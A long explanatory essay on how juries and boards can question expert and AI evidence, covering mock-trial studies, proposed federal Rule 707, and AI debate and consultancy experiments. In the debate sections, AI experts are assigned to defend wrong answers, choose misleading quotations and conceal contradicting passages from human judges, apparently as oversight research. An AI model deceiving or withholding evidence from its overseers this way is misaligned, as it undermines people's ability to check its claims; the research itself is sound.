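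Two experts disagreed about how much weaker. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (Kaye, Hans and colleagues, 2007) explains their reasoning. The FBI's database held the DNA types of 5,071 white men, none of which matched the hairs. The prosecution's expert, an FBI analyst, put the frequency of the hairs' DNA type at 1 in 5,072, apparently by adding the matching sample to the database. At that rate, about six of the roughly 29,000 white men in the area would be possible sources.

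The defence's expert pointed out that some people carry more than one type of mitochondrial DNA, a condition called heteroplasmy. Two samples from the same man can therefore differ slightly, so the FBI does not rule a man out over a difference at a single position in the sequence. Nine men in the database differed from the hairs at only one position, so the expert counted them too, which gave 10 in 5,072, or about 57 men in the area. She also objected that the database was not a random sample.

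She calculated that the match was only a tenth as strong as the prosecution claimed. To follow the dispute, jurors had to understand that the strength of the match depended on how many men the test would fail to rule out. The prosecutor wrongly told them to ignore heteroplasmy because the defendant showed no sign of it. After deliberation, 65% of jurors knew that it still mattered.

There were six conditions, with ten juries in each:

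| Condition | Notes | Questions to the experts | Checklist | Notebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (control) | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The checklist took jurors through the DNA evidence in seven steps, from whether the robber had probably worn the sweatshirt to how likely the hairs were to be the defendant's. The notebook contained both experts' slides, a glossary and a list of witnesses.

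Jurors could submit written questions during a break after each expert's testimony. Dann, a retired judge, decided which to allow. He or Hans then telephoned one of four outside DNA specialists, wrote down the reply and gave it to the jury at the next opportunity.

### Few jurors asked

Of the 160 jurors who could ask a question, 35 (22%) said they did. They came from 14 of the 20 juries and submitted 67 questions. Eighteen of these were for other witnesses or the judge and went unanswered because the experiment allowed questions only to the experts.

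Most of the 49 questions for the experts were sensible. Ten were about the FBI's database, one of the points in dispute. Five were about heteroplasmy, including two requests to explain it again. Others concerned the reliability of the method, the amount of hair analysed and the laboratory's procedures.

Among jurors who explained why they had not asked anything, 77% saw no need to, 8% said they did not understand the material well enough, and 3% said they lacked time or opportunity. Those who saw no need to ask were probably overconfident. Only 62 of the 480 jurors answered all eight questions on the main comprehension test correctly before deliberating, so most of this group almost certainly got at least one wrong.

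People who asked questions had taken an average of 12.9 mathematics and science courses at school and college, compared with 8.9 for those who could have asked but did not. Jurors with more of these courses also scored higher on the test. The people who most need to ask questions may therefore be the least likely to do so when asking is optional.

### Whether asking improved comprehension

Before deliberation, jurors averaged 5.6 out of 8 on the comprehension test (standard deviation 1.69). That is a modest score, since guessing every answer would give about 3.8. None of the aids made a significant difference at that stage. After deliberation, Dann and colleagues found improvements linked to the notebook and the checklist, but reported none linked to questions.

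The researchers also compared jurors who asked questions with those who could have asked but did not. The askers did not understand the evidence any better, according to *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005) from the National Institute of Justice, a US Department of Justice research agency that funded the experiment.

The comparison between conditions could easily have missed a real benefit, because most jurors who could ask did not. Suppose that asking a question raised a juror's score by half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points on the test. If only the 22% who asked gained anything, the average gain across everyone who could ask would be much smaller:

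0.22 × 0.5 = 0.11 standard deviations

That is less than 0.2 points. Even if the jurors' scores were independent of each other, comparing the 160 jurors who could ask questions with the 320 who could not would detect a difference that small only about one time in five. Comparing one condition with the control group, with 80 jurors in each, would detect it about one time in ten. The chances were even lower after deliberation, because members of a jury influence each other and each condition had only ten juries.

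But the researchers gave the replies to the jury, so members who hadn't asked anything could also learn from them. If the replies had raised scores by half a standard deviation for everyone on the 14 juries that asked something, the average gain would have been 0.35 standard deviations, and the experiment would probably have detected it. A large benefit to whole juries therefore seems unlikely, at least under these conditions, though it is quite possible that the few who asked benefited.

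Comparing askers with non-askers avoids the dilution, but the jurors chose whether to ask. The askers had a stronger background in mathematics and science, which should have given them higher scores even if the replies were useless. Perhaps they asked because they were unusually confused and the replies helped them catch up, or perhaps the replies did nothing. With only 35 askers, chance could also have hidden a moderate benefit.

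The experiment also tested an unusual form of questioning. Every juror who could ask questions could also take notes, so the effect of questions alone is unknown. Written replies came from an expert who worked for neither side and had not testified, rather than from the witness whose explanation had confused the juror. This independence may have made the replies more trustworthy, but jurors could not hear the witnesses defend their own claims. Jurors also had only two breaks in which to think of questions, whereas Dann and colleagues estimate that a real trial of this kind would last two to four days.

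A board that spends an hour with an AI company's testers could ask follow-up questions, but it might have even less time to think of its first question. The Delaware result is a reason not to assume that asking questions will improve the board's understanding, but it is only weak evidence that it won't.

### Checklists and notebooks

After deliberation, jurors with notebooks scored higher than those without on both the eight-question test and a longer version with two extra questions about probability. Jurors with checklists scored higher than those without on the longer test, but on the eight-question test the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

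These results are less certain than they sound. Chance alone would produce notebook differences this large about one time in 25, and the researchers tested four aids on two versions of the test, which made it more likely that at least one difference would appear by chance. None of the five groups given aids scored significantly better than the control group. Jurors with notebooks and jurors with all four aids did outscore those who could only take notes, but the notes-only group may have done unusually badly. The effect of education was much clearer than that of any aid.

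The National Institute of Justice adds that jurors who used their notebook or checklist understood the evidence better than those who had one but ignored it. But few jurors ignored them (147 of the 160 with notebooks looked through theirs), and those who did may have been less attentive in general.

Notebooks plausibly helped, because they gave everyone the same information, including people who would never have asked for it. A juror who had forgotten what heteroplasmy meant could look it up without admitting it. Jurors mostly used the notebooks for the experts' slides, which had appeared only briefly on screen.

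The juries rarely used the checklist as its designers intended. Only two of the 20 juries that had one tried to work through it together, and both gave up about halfway when they began to discuss other evidence. Most jurors had read it on their own, and 69% found it at least somewhat helpful. A committee could use a similar list for an AI test result, but the chair would probably have to lead the members through it to get them to finish.

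### What deliberation added

Average scores on the eight-question test rose from 5.6 to 5.8 after deliberation. The increase was small but statistically significant. Some of it may have come from seeing the same questions twice, since every jury deliberated and there was no group to compare them with. It was also uneven:

| Statement | Correct before deliberation | Correct after deliberation |
|---|---|---|
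| Mitochondrial DNA comes from both parents (false) | 84% | 89% |
| Analysts compare about 600 positions in the sequence (true) | 58% | 68% |
| A match means the same sequence in both samples (true) | 59% | 66% |
| The match is irrelevant because many others could be the source (false) | 51% | 51% |
| There is about a 1% chance that someone else did it (false) | 43% | 32% |

Deliberation seems to have helped most with simple facts, which one juror can remember and tell the others. It did not help jurors work out what the match implied about guilt. The last statement reflects the prosecutor's fallacy, and more people failed to reject it after deliberating. Some of them may have reached about 1% legitimately, by counting the other evidence too.

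Some jurors did reason well about how to combine the evidence. One started with the defence's 57 possible men and argued that few of them would also have the right build, a facial scar, a blue hooded sweatshirt and a sudden supply of cash. Jurors made this kind of argument in 36 of the 60 juries. Of those 36 juries, 44% convicted and 28% acquitted. Of the other 24, 17% convicted and 67% acquitted. The remaining juries in both groups could not agree on a verdict.

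The argument may have persuaded people, but jurors who already favoured conviction had more reason to make it. Evenly divided juries would also have talked for longer, giving someone more time to think of it. Dann and colleagues leave the cause open.

Deliberation can also reveal gaps that nobody noticed during the testimony. Twenty juries sent the judge 28 questions during deliberation. Most were about the law, usually the meaning of reasonable doubt, and he answered those. Three were requests for more evidence, and he told the jurors to decide on what they had already heard. Members of a board or committee have more freedom and could discuss a result among themselves before the expert leaves.

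## Cross-examination and opposing experts

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science away from juries. The justices thought that if a judge let some through, cross-examination, opposing evidence and instructions on the burden of proof would limit the damage. This assumes that hearing other people question an expert helps jurors tell good evidence from bad, but it might only make them doubt everything the expert says. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera has spent much of her career testing this assumption and reviews the results in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*.

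### The lawyer has to notice the flaw

Lawyers can expose a flaw in a study only if they notice it. Kovera, Russano and McAuliff (2002) asked lawyers how they would respond to an expert in a sexual harassment case who planned to testify about her own research on how sexually suggestive material affected men's behaviour towards women at work. Each lawyer read about either a sound study or one with no control group, a confound (a second difference between the groups that could explain the result), or an experimenter whose expectations could have influenced the outcome.

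Nearly all the lawyers (95%) said they would ask the judge to exclude the testimony, whichever version they read. Few planned to ask the expert about problems of this kind, and those who read about the sound study questioned its design as often as those who read about a flawed one. Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, which summarises later work by Chorn and Kovera, reports that most said they routinely try to exclude experts who hurt their case. This may be good for the client, but if lawyers object to sound studies as often as to flawed ones, judges can't use an objection to tell whether a study is sound.

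Florida state judges did no better with the same material. They admitted the testimony at the same rate whether the study was sound or flawed, and they rarely mentioned the flaw when they gave their reasons. In a national survey, 91% of state trial judges thought they should screen scientific evidence, but only 52% thought their education had prepared them to do it.

Some flawed studies will therefore reach juries, and the opposing lawyer may not know what is wrong with them. Researchers who study cross-examination avoid this problem by scripting the questions. Their experiments show what a well-prepared lawyer could achieve, but the questioning jurors usually hear may be less effective.

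### What a well-prepared lawyer can achieve

Jurors can sometimes spot a missing control group without help. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, varied the research behind an expert's testimony in a case with a child victim. Participants rated the evidence lower when the study had no control group, but not when it had a confound or a biased experimenter. Kovera's review is more pessimistic and cites experiments in which jurors missed all three flaws. McAuliff and Duckworth also found that when the control group was missing, participants rated the defendant's guilt higher if the study had been published. Publication gave undue weight to a flawed study in this case, though it is usually a reasonable sign of quality.

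Cross-examination can help jurors recognise the problem with a study that has no control group. Austin and Kovera (2015) found this effect when the questions were scientifically informed, and Chorn and Kovera count two studies with that result.

The benefit has not extended to other flaws. Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert (1999) used a hostile work environment case and varied the research's construct validity, meaning whether it measured the right thing. The weaker research influenced verdicts as much as the stronger research, and cross-examination did not help jurors tell them apart.

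Chorn and Kovera (2019) tried again with a psychologist who had tested the intelligence of someone involved in a lawsuit. They presented 192 mock jurors with one of three versions of her work:

- She used a highly reliable test and did not know what result to expect.
- She used the same test but did know what result to expect, which could have biased her.
- She did not know what result to expect but used a less reliable test, meaning one that gives less consistent results.

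In some trials, the cross-examination addressed these points directly. The psychologist said how reliable the test was and, in the biased version, admitted that her results could be invalid because she had tested only children who school officials thought might need remedial classes. A real lawyer would probably not get a clearer answer, yet the questions did not help the jurors evaluate the test.

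This result is weaker than it looks. The psychologist described the less reliable test as having "average" reliability, which may not have sounded like a problem to jurors. The experiment was also small for its purpose. If Chorn and Kovera spread the jurors evenly over three versions of the test and two kinds of cross-examination, each combination had 32 people. If good questions widened the gap between jurors' ratings of a sound test and a flawed one by half a standard deviation, a moderate improvement, a comparison of groups that size would detect it only about three times in ten. The experiment could therefore easily have missed a moderate benefit, although Chorn and Kovera call cross-examination ineffective for these flaws.

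### When a second expert disagrees

An opposing expert should be better than a lawyer at recognising a bad study. To test whether this helps jurors, Levett and Kovera (2008) wrote a trial transcript in which an expert testified for the defence. The expert's research was sound in some versions and flawed in others. The prosecution called either no expert, an expert who gave standard opposing testimony, or an expert who addressed the methods behind the defence expert's research.

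Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert. It made no difference whether the defence's research was sound, or whether the prosecution's expert discussed its methods. According to Kovera's review, the disagreement made jurors doubt that other scientists accepted the research, and then doubt what both experts said. Jurors became more sceptical without getting better at telling sound research from flawed research.

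The jurors' reasoning was understandable, but a disagreement in court is weak evidence of how divided a field is, because each side chooses its own expert. If 99 out of 100 specialists accept a method, the side disputing it needs to hire only the hundredth. In this trial the scepticism also hurt the defendant, because jurors came to doubt his expert.

Opposing experts have done better in other experiments. In one mock trial for sexual assault, 155 participants heard invalid testimony about a hair comparison. More of them voted not guilty when a defence expert explained the limits of the comparison, but verdicts did not change when the judge gave instructions about it instead.

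Jones and Kovera (2015) found that an opposing expert helped jurors distinguish good research from bad if the expert used a visual demonstration. The expert used it to go through the flaws in the other expert's study one by one and explain how they undermined the conclusions. Kovera presents this as the exception in her research on opposing experts.

### Why the results differ

The results depend largely on the flaw. The table lists those reported in Kovera's review and in Chorn and Kovera's discussion of earlier work, but omits the visual demonstration. A dash means that neither source gives a result.

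| Flaw | Informed cross-examination | Opposing expert |
|---|---|---|
| No control group | Helped in two studies | Helped slightly |
| Confound | – | Did not help |
| Tester knew what result to expect | Did not help | – |
| Test gives inconsistent results | Did not help | – |
| Research measures the wrong thing | Did not help | – |

Chorn and Kovera suggest that control groups may be more familiar to the public than the other ideas. They are also easier to explain, since a lawyer can almost make the point by asking "compared with what?" Confounds are harder because jurors have to imagine a second explanation for the result and judge how likely it is. Jurors also have to accept that an honest professional can bias a result without noticing before they can see why a tester's expectations matter.

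Naming a flaw and briefly explaining why it matters is therefore not always enough, since Chorn and Kovera's psychologist did both. The visual demonstration may have worked because it connected each flaw to the expert's conclusion and let jurors follow the argument step by step. In an ordinary cross-examination, jurors have to assemble that argument themselves from a series of answers. Someone who challenges an AI test result might do better to show how the result could have come out differently than to say only that the test was flawed. One experiment with jurors is weak evidence for this advice, but following it takes little effort.

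All the participants in the hair comparison study heard invalid evidence, so the extra acquittals could mean that they understood its limits or that they trusted forensic science less in general. *How Cross‐Examination on Subjectivity and Bias Affects Jurors’ Evaluations* (Thompson and Scurich, 2019) has the same problem. Thompson and Scurich recruited jurors at a county courthouse and presented a hypothetical case in which the main prosecution witness was a forensic dentist. Some jurors heard a lawyer question him about how subjective his interpretations were, and about information he had seen that was irrelevant to his task but might have biased him. Those jurors found him less credible than the others did.

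That reaction may well be right, because a dentist who knows too much about a case can see the match he expects. But to show that the questions made jurors more discerning, researchers would need to put equally hostile questions to a dentist who had worked without the biasing information.

An opposing expert can also reach a different conclusion instead of only criticising the method, and then jurors have good reason to change their minds even if the original study was sound. How far they should move depends on how reliable each expert is. Suppose jurors start out thinking that a fingerprint is as likely as not to be the defendant's. The prosecution's expert, who is right 90% of the time, says it is his. The defence's expert says it isn't. If their mistakes are independent, the jurors should end up here:

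| How often the defence's expert is right | Chance the print is the defendant's |
|---|---|
| 90% | 50% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 86% |

Jurors who decide that the experts cancel each other out will say 50% every time, which is correct only in the first row. In the third row, they have given a weak expert as much weight as a strong one. A panel that hears two conflicting opinions about an AI system can therefore usefully ask how often each expert's method has been right before.

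### Questioning experts together and appointing neutral ones

Some courts have the parties' experts testify together instead of one after another. Australian courts did much to develop this procedure, which is called concurrent evidence and which lawyers often call "hot-tubbing". Experts in the same field usually meet before the hearing and write down where they agree and disagree. At the hearing, the judge takes them through the disagreements one at a time, and they can comment on each other's answers and question each other directly. Courts mainly use the procedure in cases that a judge decides without a jury.

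Concurrent evidence might reduce the scepticism that Levett and Kovera found. Their jurors took one disagreement as a sign that scientists did not accept the research. A joint statement would show jurors how much the experts agreed on. The judge also hears both experts answer a question within a minute or two instead of days apart. But a confident expert could dominate a hesitant one who is right, and two experts with the same training may overlook the same problem.

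A court can also appoint its own expert. US federal judges have this power under Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence but seldom use it. Either side may cross-examine the expert, and the judge can decide whether the jury learns that the court made the appointment. The expert doesn't work for either side, but jurors may defer to someone the court has chosen, so that one person's mistake could decide the case. The judge also faces a problem similar to the jurors', which is deciding which expert to trust.

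None of the experiments described above tested either procedure. The Delaware mock trial came closest, because its jurors could send written questions to outside DNA specialists, but too few did so for it to be a good test of neutral experts.

A board could borrow from both procedures. Before a meeting about an AI system, it could ask the company's testers and an outside evaluator to write a joint note on what they dispute and what evidence would settle it. Even if the directors learned nothing from the discussion, they would know which points the specialists did not dispute.

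### Evidence with no witness to question

All of these procedures need a person who can answer questions, but a machine's output may come without one. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin notes that no American evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. Under cross-examination, the officer could describe what he typed and what appeared on the screen, but he couldn't explain why the system reached that conclusion.

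If an expert witness relies on an AI system, federal Rule 702 already requires the side that calls the expert to show that the methods are reliable. That requirement doesn't apply when nobody calls an expert. Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) describes a witness who presents a facial recognition result but merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works. The committee doubts that the rule against hearsay would help. That rule keeps out second-hand statements because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker, and an AI process can't be cross-examined at all. Bellin seems to disagree, judging by the title of his article, *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*.

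The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707, which would apply the reliability requirements of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert. The first draft covered all "machine-generated" evidence except the output of simple scientific instruments such as thermometers. After public comments, the committee narrowed the rule to evidence generated by artificial intelligence and added a requirement to notify the other side in advance. Under the revised draft, a party would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

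A note attached to the draft lists what judges should consider:

- whether the training data suit the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it
- whether the opposing side has access to the system and enough information about how it works

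Sometimes nobody can explain how a system reached its answer. The note advises judges to exclude most evidence from such systems unless an expert can describe how the system learned and show, for example through validation studies, that it is rarely wrong. Accepting an error rate in place of an explanation is reasonable if the tests resemble the case at hand.

Most of this list would also suit a board that receives an AI evaluation result. The board is in a better position than a court faced with an unexplained output, because it can insist that someone who chose the test, ran it or interpreted the scores attend the meeting.

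The draft rule would mostly help the judge decide what to admit. Jurors would still have to weigh whatever the judge admitted, possibly without a witness to question, because a party could use an expert to satisfy the judge and then present the output at trial without one. The opposing side could respond with data, its own expert, or examples of contradictory outputs from the system. The note says the lack of cross-examination is still a concern. It suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machine output can be wrong and that they should not assume it is reliable just because a machine produced it. This may not be enough, since the judge's instructions made no difference in the hair comparison experiment.

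Chorn and Kovera cite research in which mock jurors were less critical of scientific evidence in a trial than outside one, apparently because they assumed that evidence admitted at trial was valid. AI output goes unchecked if a judge accepts it at face value and the jurors assume that the judge has checked it. Lawyers have warned that judges are already accepting AI output at face value, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

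### Where Rule 707 stands

Rule 707 is not in force and may never take effect. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026.

The Justice Department argued that existing rules were enough and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". The American Association for Justice objected that the draft could make it harder to use familiar evidence such as surveillance footage and location data. Others worried that the cost of technical experts would favour rich litigants. Supporters included the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, which said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

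In May 2026 the committee decided not to publish its revised draft until specialists in AI and law had examined it. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. The specialists met the committee in Boston on October 15 and struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that by November 3 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules.

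Ontario may act sooner. A committee there has sent the province's attorney general draft rules for civil cases that would require parties to disclose which AI system they used, what prompts they gave it and how its makers trained it. Judges would still decide whether the output was reliable. One of the people who worked on the draft wrote in The Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) that he expected the final text imminently. With the prompts, an opposing expert could repeat the question or reword it and see whether the system's answer changes.

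## Questioning an AI system that argues or explains

A police officer who reads out an AI system's conclusion can't explain how the system reached it, but anyone with access to the system can ask it more questions. How much the replies help depends partly on whether the system's task is to inform people or to persuade them. Some researchers study persuasion to learn how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In their experiments, human or AI experts argue for answers that may be wrong. Other researchers study systems that explain a result or a document to a reader without arguing for a side.

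### How consultancy and debate work

The best-known experiments on persuasion use reading comprehension. A participant called the judge sees a question about a science-fiction story, with one right and one wrong answer, but cannot read the story. The question might be why a captain turns his ship around, with the answers "to rescue a stranded crew member" and "to avoid a patrol". General knowledge doesn't help because the story is fiction, so the judge has to rely on experts who have read it.

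In a consultancy, the judge questions a single expert. The researchers pick at random which answer the expert must defend, so the expert argues for the wrong one about half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The expert makes a case and then replies to the judge's questions. After a few rounds, the judge chooses an answer and says how confident they are in it.

In a debate, two experts defend opposite answers. They write their opening arguments without seeing each other's, and in later rounds each can criticize what the other has written. The judge of a static debate only reads the finished transcript, while in an interactive debate the judge can comment or ask either expert questions between rounds, and both experts see what the judge writes.

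Software marks every quotation that matches the story word for word, so an expert can't pass off an invented quotation as real, but can still choose a misleading one. To defend the patrol answer, an expert might quote a line where the captain watches a patrol ship on his screen and leave out the distress call he hears a page later.

### When people did the arguing

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 19 people at New York University, most from its debate team, who served as both experts and judges. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. When a consultant defended the wrong answer, judges chose it 40% of the time, even though they could ask questions for as long as they liked, with a small deduction from their score.

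Consultancy judges were also badly overconfident. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. A judge who says 95% scores about −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong. Consultancy judges averaged −1.24, and the penalty for extra rounds explains only about 0.2 of that. They were right about three quarters of the time, yet they would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start. Debate judges averaged −0.89 and needed fewer rounds.

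The comparison was imperfect because the consultancies began about four months after the debates and the pool of participants changed. Judges may have had more practice by the time of the consultancies, which should have helped them there, so this flaw probably doesn't explain why debate did better.

Michael and colleagues also used GPT-4, a leading model at the time, as the expert. Judges were right in 78% of AI debates and 80% of AI consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges who questioned it without an opposing debater were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, but 74% when it defended the right one. These results are now dated and are a poor guide to how well people would recognize when a current model is defending a wrong answer.

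### Reading a debate or taking part in it

Because the judges at New York University could ask questions in both formats, that experiment can't show whether the questions helped. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, separated the two things. Their experts were copies of GPT-4-Turbo, another leading model of its day. For each argument, the model wrote 16 versions and the researchers used whichever one an AI rater found most persuasive. Human judges worked with four formats:

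| Format | Who argues | Who asks questions |
|---|---|---|
| Static debate | Two AI experts | Nobody |
| Interactive debate | Two AI experts | The human judge |
| Static consultancy | One AI expert | Another AI model |
| Interactive consultancy | One AI expert | The human judge |

Each exchange had three rounds and at most 900 words. The researchers trained 30 paid judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges made 953 judgements about 47 questions and were not told whether they had been right. They chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

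Judges who questioned the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a transcript. Khan and colleagues call this surprising, since a judge can use questions to direct the debate towards whatever they are least sure about. AI judges did slightly worse when they could ask questions.

The human result is reasonably strong evidence against a large benefit. Each kind of debate received roughly 240 judgements, enough to rule out an improvement of ten points but not one of five. Static debate had also left little room for improvement. In earlier research, people who had read the stories themselves got 89% of a similar, slightly less selective set of questions right.

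### Why the questions added so little

In a debate, the opposing expert already brings out much of what a judge's questions could. If one expert says the captain feared the patrol, the other can quote the distress call even if the judge doesn't think to ask about it.

The format also limited what questions could achieve. A three-round debate gave judges only two chances to ask questions. Debaters had 150 words per turn whether or not they had a question to answer, so answering one left less space for other evidence. Longer answers or more rounds might have made the questions more useful, and 44% of the judges who filled in a feedback form said they wanted more than three rounds.

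Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of all 161 incorrect judgements, along with the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, to find out why the judges went wrong. An error could have several causes.

| Cause | Share of wrong consultancy judgements | Share of wrong debate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not draw out key evidence from the consultant | 74% | – |
| Judge trusted the consultant without plausible evidence | 14% | – |
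| Expert with the right answer chose poor quotations | 13% | 67% |
| Expert with the right answer did not properly rebut the other side | – | 26% |
| Judge misread the exchange or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
| Expert with the right answer did not address the judge's questions | 3% | 5% |

Most debate errors happened because the debater with the right answer failed to use the best passage in the story. A judge who hasn't seen that passage can't easily ask for it. Debaters seldom caused an error by ignoring a question, so better replies to judges' questions would have prevented few mistakes.

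Questioning failed more directly in the consultancy errors. Judges often suspected that the consultant was hiding something and asked about it, but did not get the evidence. They then couldn't tell whether the consultant was concealing a passage or no such passage existed. Michael and colleagues found the same problem with human consultants, where it contributed to 52% of the wrong judgements, although careful questioning sometimes brought out the evidence.

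The lack of a counterargument is much better evidence for an answer when an opponent was looking for one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a judge starts at 50% and asks the consultant whether anything in the story contradicts the answer. A consultant with the right answer truthfully says no. If a consultant with the wrong answer also says no nine times out of ten, the likelihood ratio of that reply is 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, and the judge should move only to 53%. In a debate, an opponent can search the story for the contradiction. If the opponent finds it four times out of five, the judge sees no contradiction for a wrong answer only one time in five. The likelihood ratio of seeing no contradiction is then 5, and the judge who sees none should move to 83%.

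Questions may still help when there is no opponent. When AI judges read consultancies of up to six rounds, in which another model asked the questions, they became more accurate as the rounds went on, and consultants with the wrong answer became less persuasive. The extra rounds also added quotations, so the questions may not explain all of the improvement. With human judges, Khan and colleagues report no significant difference between the static and interactive formats. That comparison can't show how much questions help in a consultancy, because an AI model asked questions in the static version too. It suggests, though, that people were no better than the model at questioning a consultant.

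AI judges became less accurate when the researchers used more persuasive models as consultants, but more accurate when they used more persuasive models as debaters. If the same holds for people and for newer models, questioning a single AI expert has become riskier since these experiments, at least when the expert has something to hide.

### What debate does not settle

These judges did better than the mock jurors who came to doubt both experts when an opposing expert testified. One reason is that the judges had to choose between two answers, one of which was certainly right, so they could distrust both experts equally and still pick the answer supported by the better quotation. A jury with the same doubts may acquit, and a board may do nothing. The experiment measures whether people can tell the stronger case from the weaker one, but not whether a disagreement would deter them from acting.

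The judges also lacked only access to the full text, and could understand any passage they saw. Many of the questions depended on a few lines of a short story. A director who receives the full records of an AI test may still be unable to interpret them. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may differ from their judges in reasoning ability as well as information, and that some evidence is much harder to quote than a story.

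The most encouraging result for a panel may be that combining several people's judgments improved accuracy. When the researchers added up the confidence that six people had separately given to each answer, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. It is unclear whether this made up for individual judges' mistakes or individual debaters' poor performances. Pooling would probably help less if the panel members had all heard the same bad answer, or had persuaded one another before they voted.

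### Judges who already have an opinion

Unlike people reading about a fictional captain, real panels often already have views about the matter in front of them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, therefore tested debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. They recruited 68 people as judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o, the AI expert, had access to relevant sources and cited them. The judges gave an initial answer, went through three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then answered again.

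Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancies. Debate helped people with mainstream and sceptical views about equally. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% among people with mainstream views but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics.

The consultancy results depended heavily on whether the consultant happened to have the right answer:

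| Judge's answer at the start | Answer the consultant defended | Sessions | Judges right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

Overall, judges were right in about 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of those with an incorrect one. About half of the judges who began with the right answer gave it up after an incorrect consultant argued against it. Being able to ask questions did not prevent this. It may have made such changes less common, but the experiment did not test this, because judges could ask questions in every session.

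Judges' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right in both formats. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between the probability a person states and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancies, considerably worse. A board that heard from a single persuasive AI adviser could end up confident in a wrong conclusion.

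These judges heard from a consultant who was wrong about half the time by design. Most real advisers are right more often, and judges could easily do better with a single adviser who is nearly always right than with a debate in which half of the arguments support the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst case, and it is most relevant to a panel with particular reason to distrust its source.

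### Asking about an explanation

People more often question an AI system to understand something than to settle a dispute. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023) describes an experiment on explanations of neural networks, the type of program behind most modern AI. Participants chose which of three networks would be most accurate on new data. All three gave identical answers on the examples shown and differed only in their reasons, which the explanations revealed, so anyone who misunderstood the explanations could only guess.

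Participants could then discuss the explanations freely with what looked like a chatbot but was a human specialist (a "Wizard-of-Oz" set-up). The conversations significantly improved self-reported comprehension, acceptance and trust, as well as "collaboration", which seems to refer to the choice of network. That choice is the more important result, because self-reported comprehension measures how well participants felt they understood. Since a skilled human gave the answers, the results are probably close to the best one could have hoped for from a chatbot in 2023.

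Answering a reader's question correctly does not always correct the misunderstanding behind it. The researchers who built *Explanation Navigator* first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw three kinds of explanation for one applicant's score:

- a chart of how much each fact about the applicant had raised or lowered the score
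- the smallest set of changes that would give the applicant a better score
- curves that showed how the score would change if one fact, such as the rate of on-time payments, were different and the rest stayed the same

No single explanation contained enough information to answer every question the interviewers asked. A steep curve shows that the score would change quickly if the payment rate changed, but not which fact mattered most to the current score. All nine participants tried to work that out from the curves anyway. They read the explanations correctly, but they rarely noticed when an explanation did not contain the answer. Instead, they came up with a plausible one.

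The interviewers then let participants consult a chatbot, which answered each question with whichever explanation could address it. Participants often kept their misreadings. One participant, P7, read the correct chart for what had mattered most but still preferred to get this information from the curves. The chatbot had answered the question without mentioning that the curves could not answer it. Showing all three explanations side by side did not reliably help either, and some participants thought the extra charts confirmed their mistake.

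Before answering, *Explanation Navigator* checks whether the explanation on the screen can support the conclusion the user wants to draw. If it can't, the system gives the user the reason and supplies an explanation that can.

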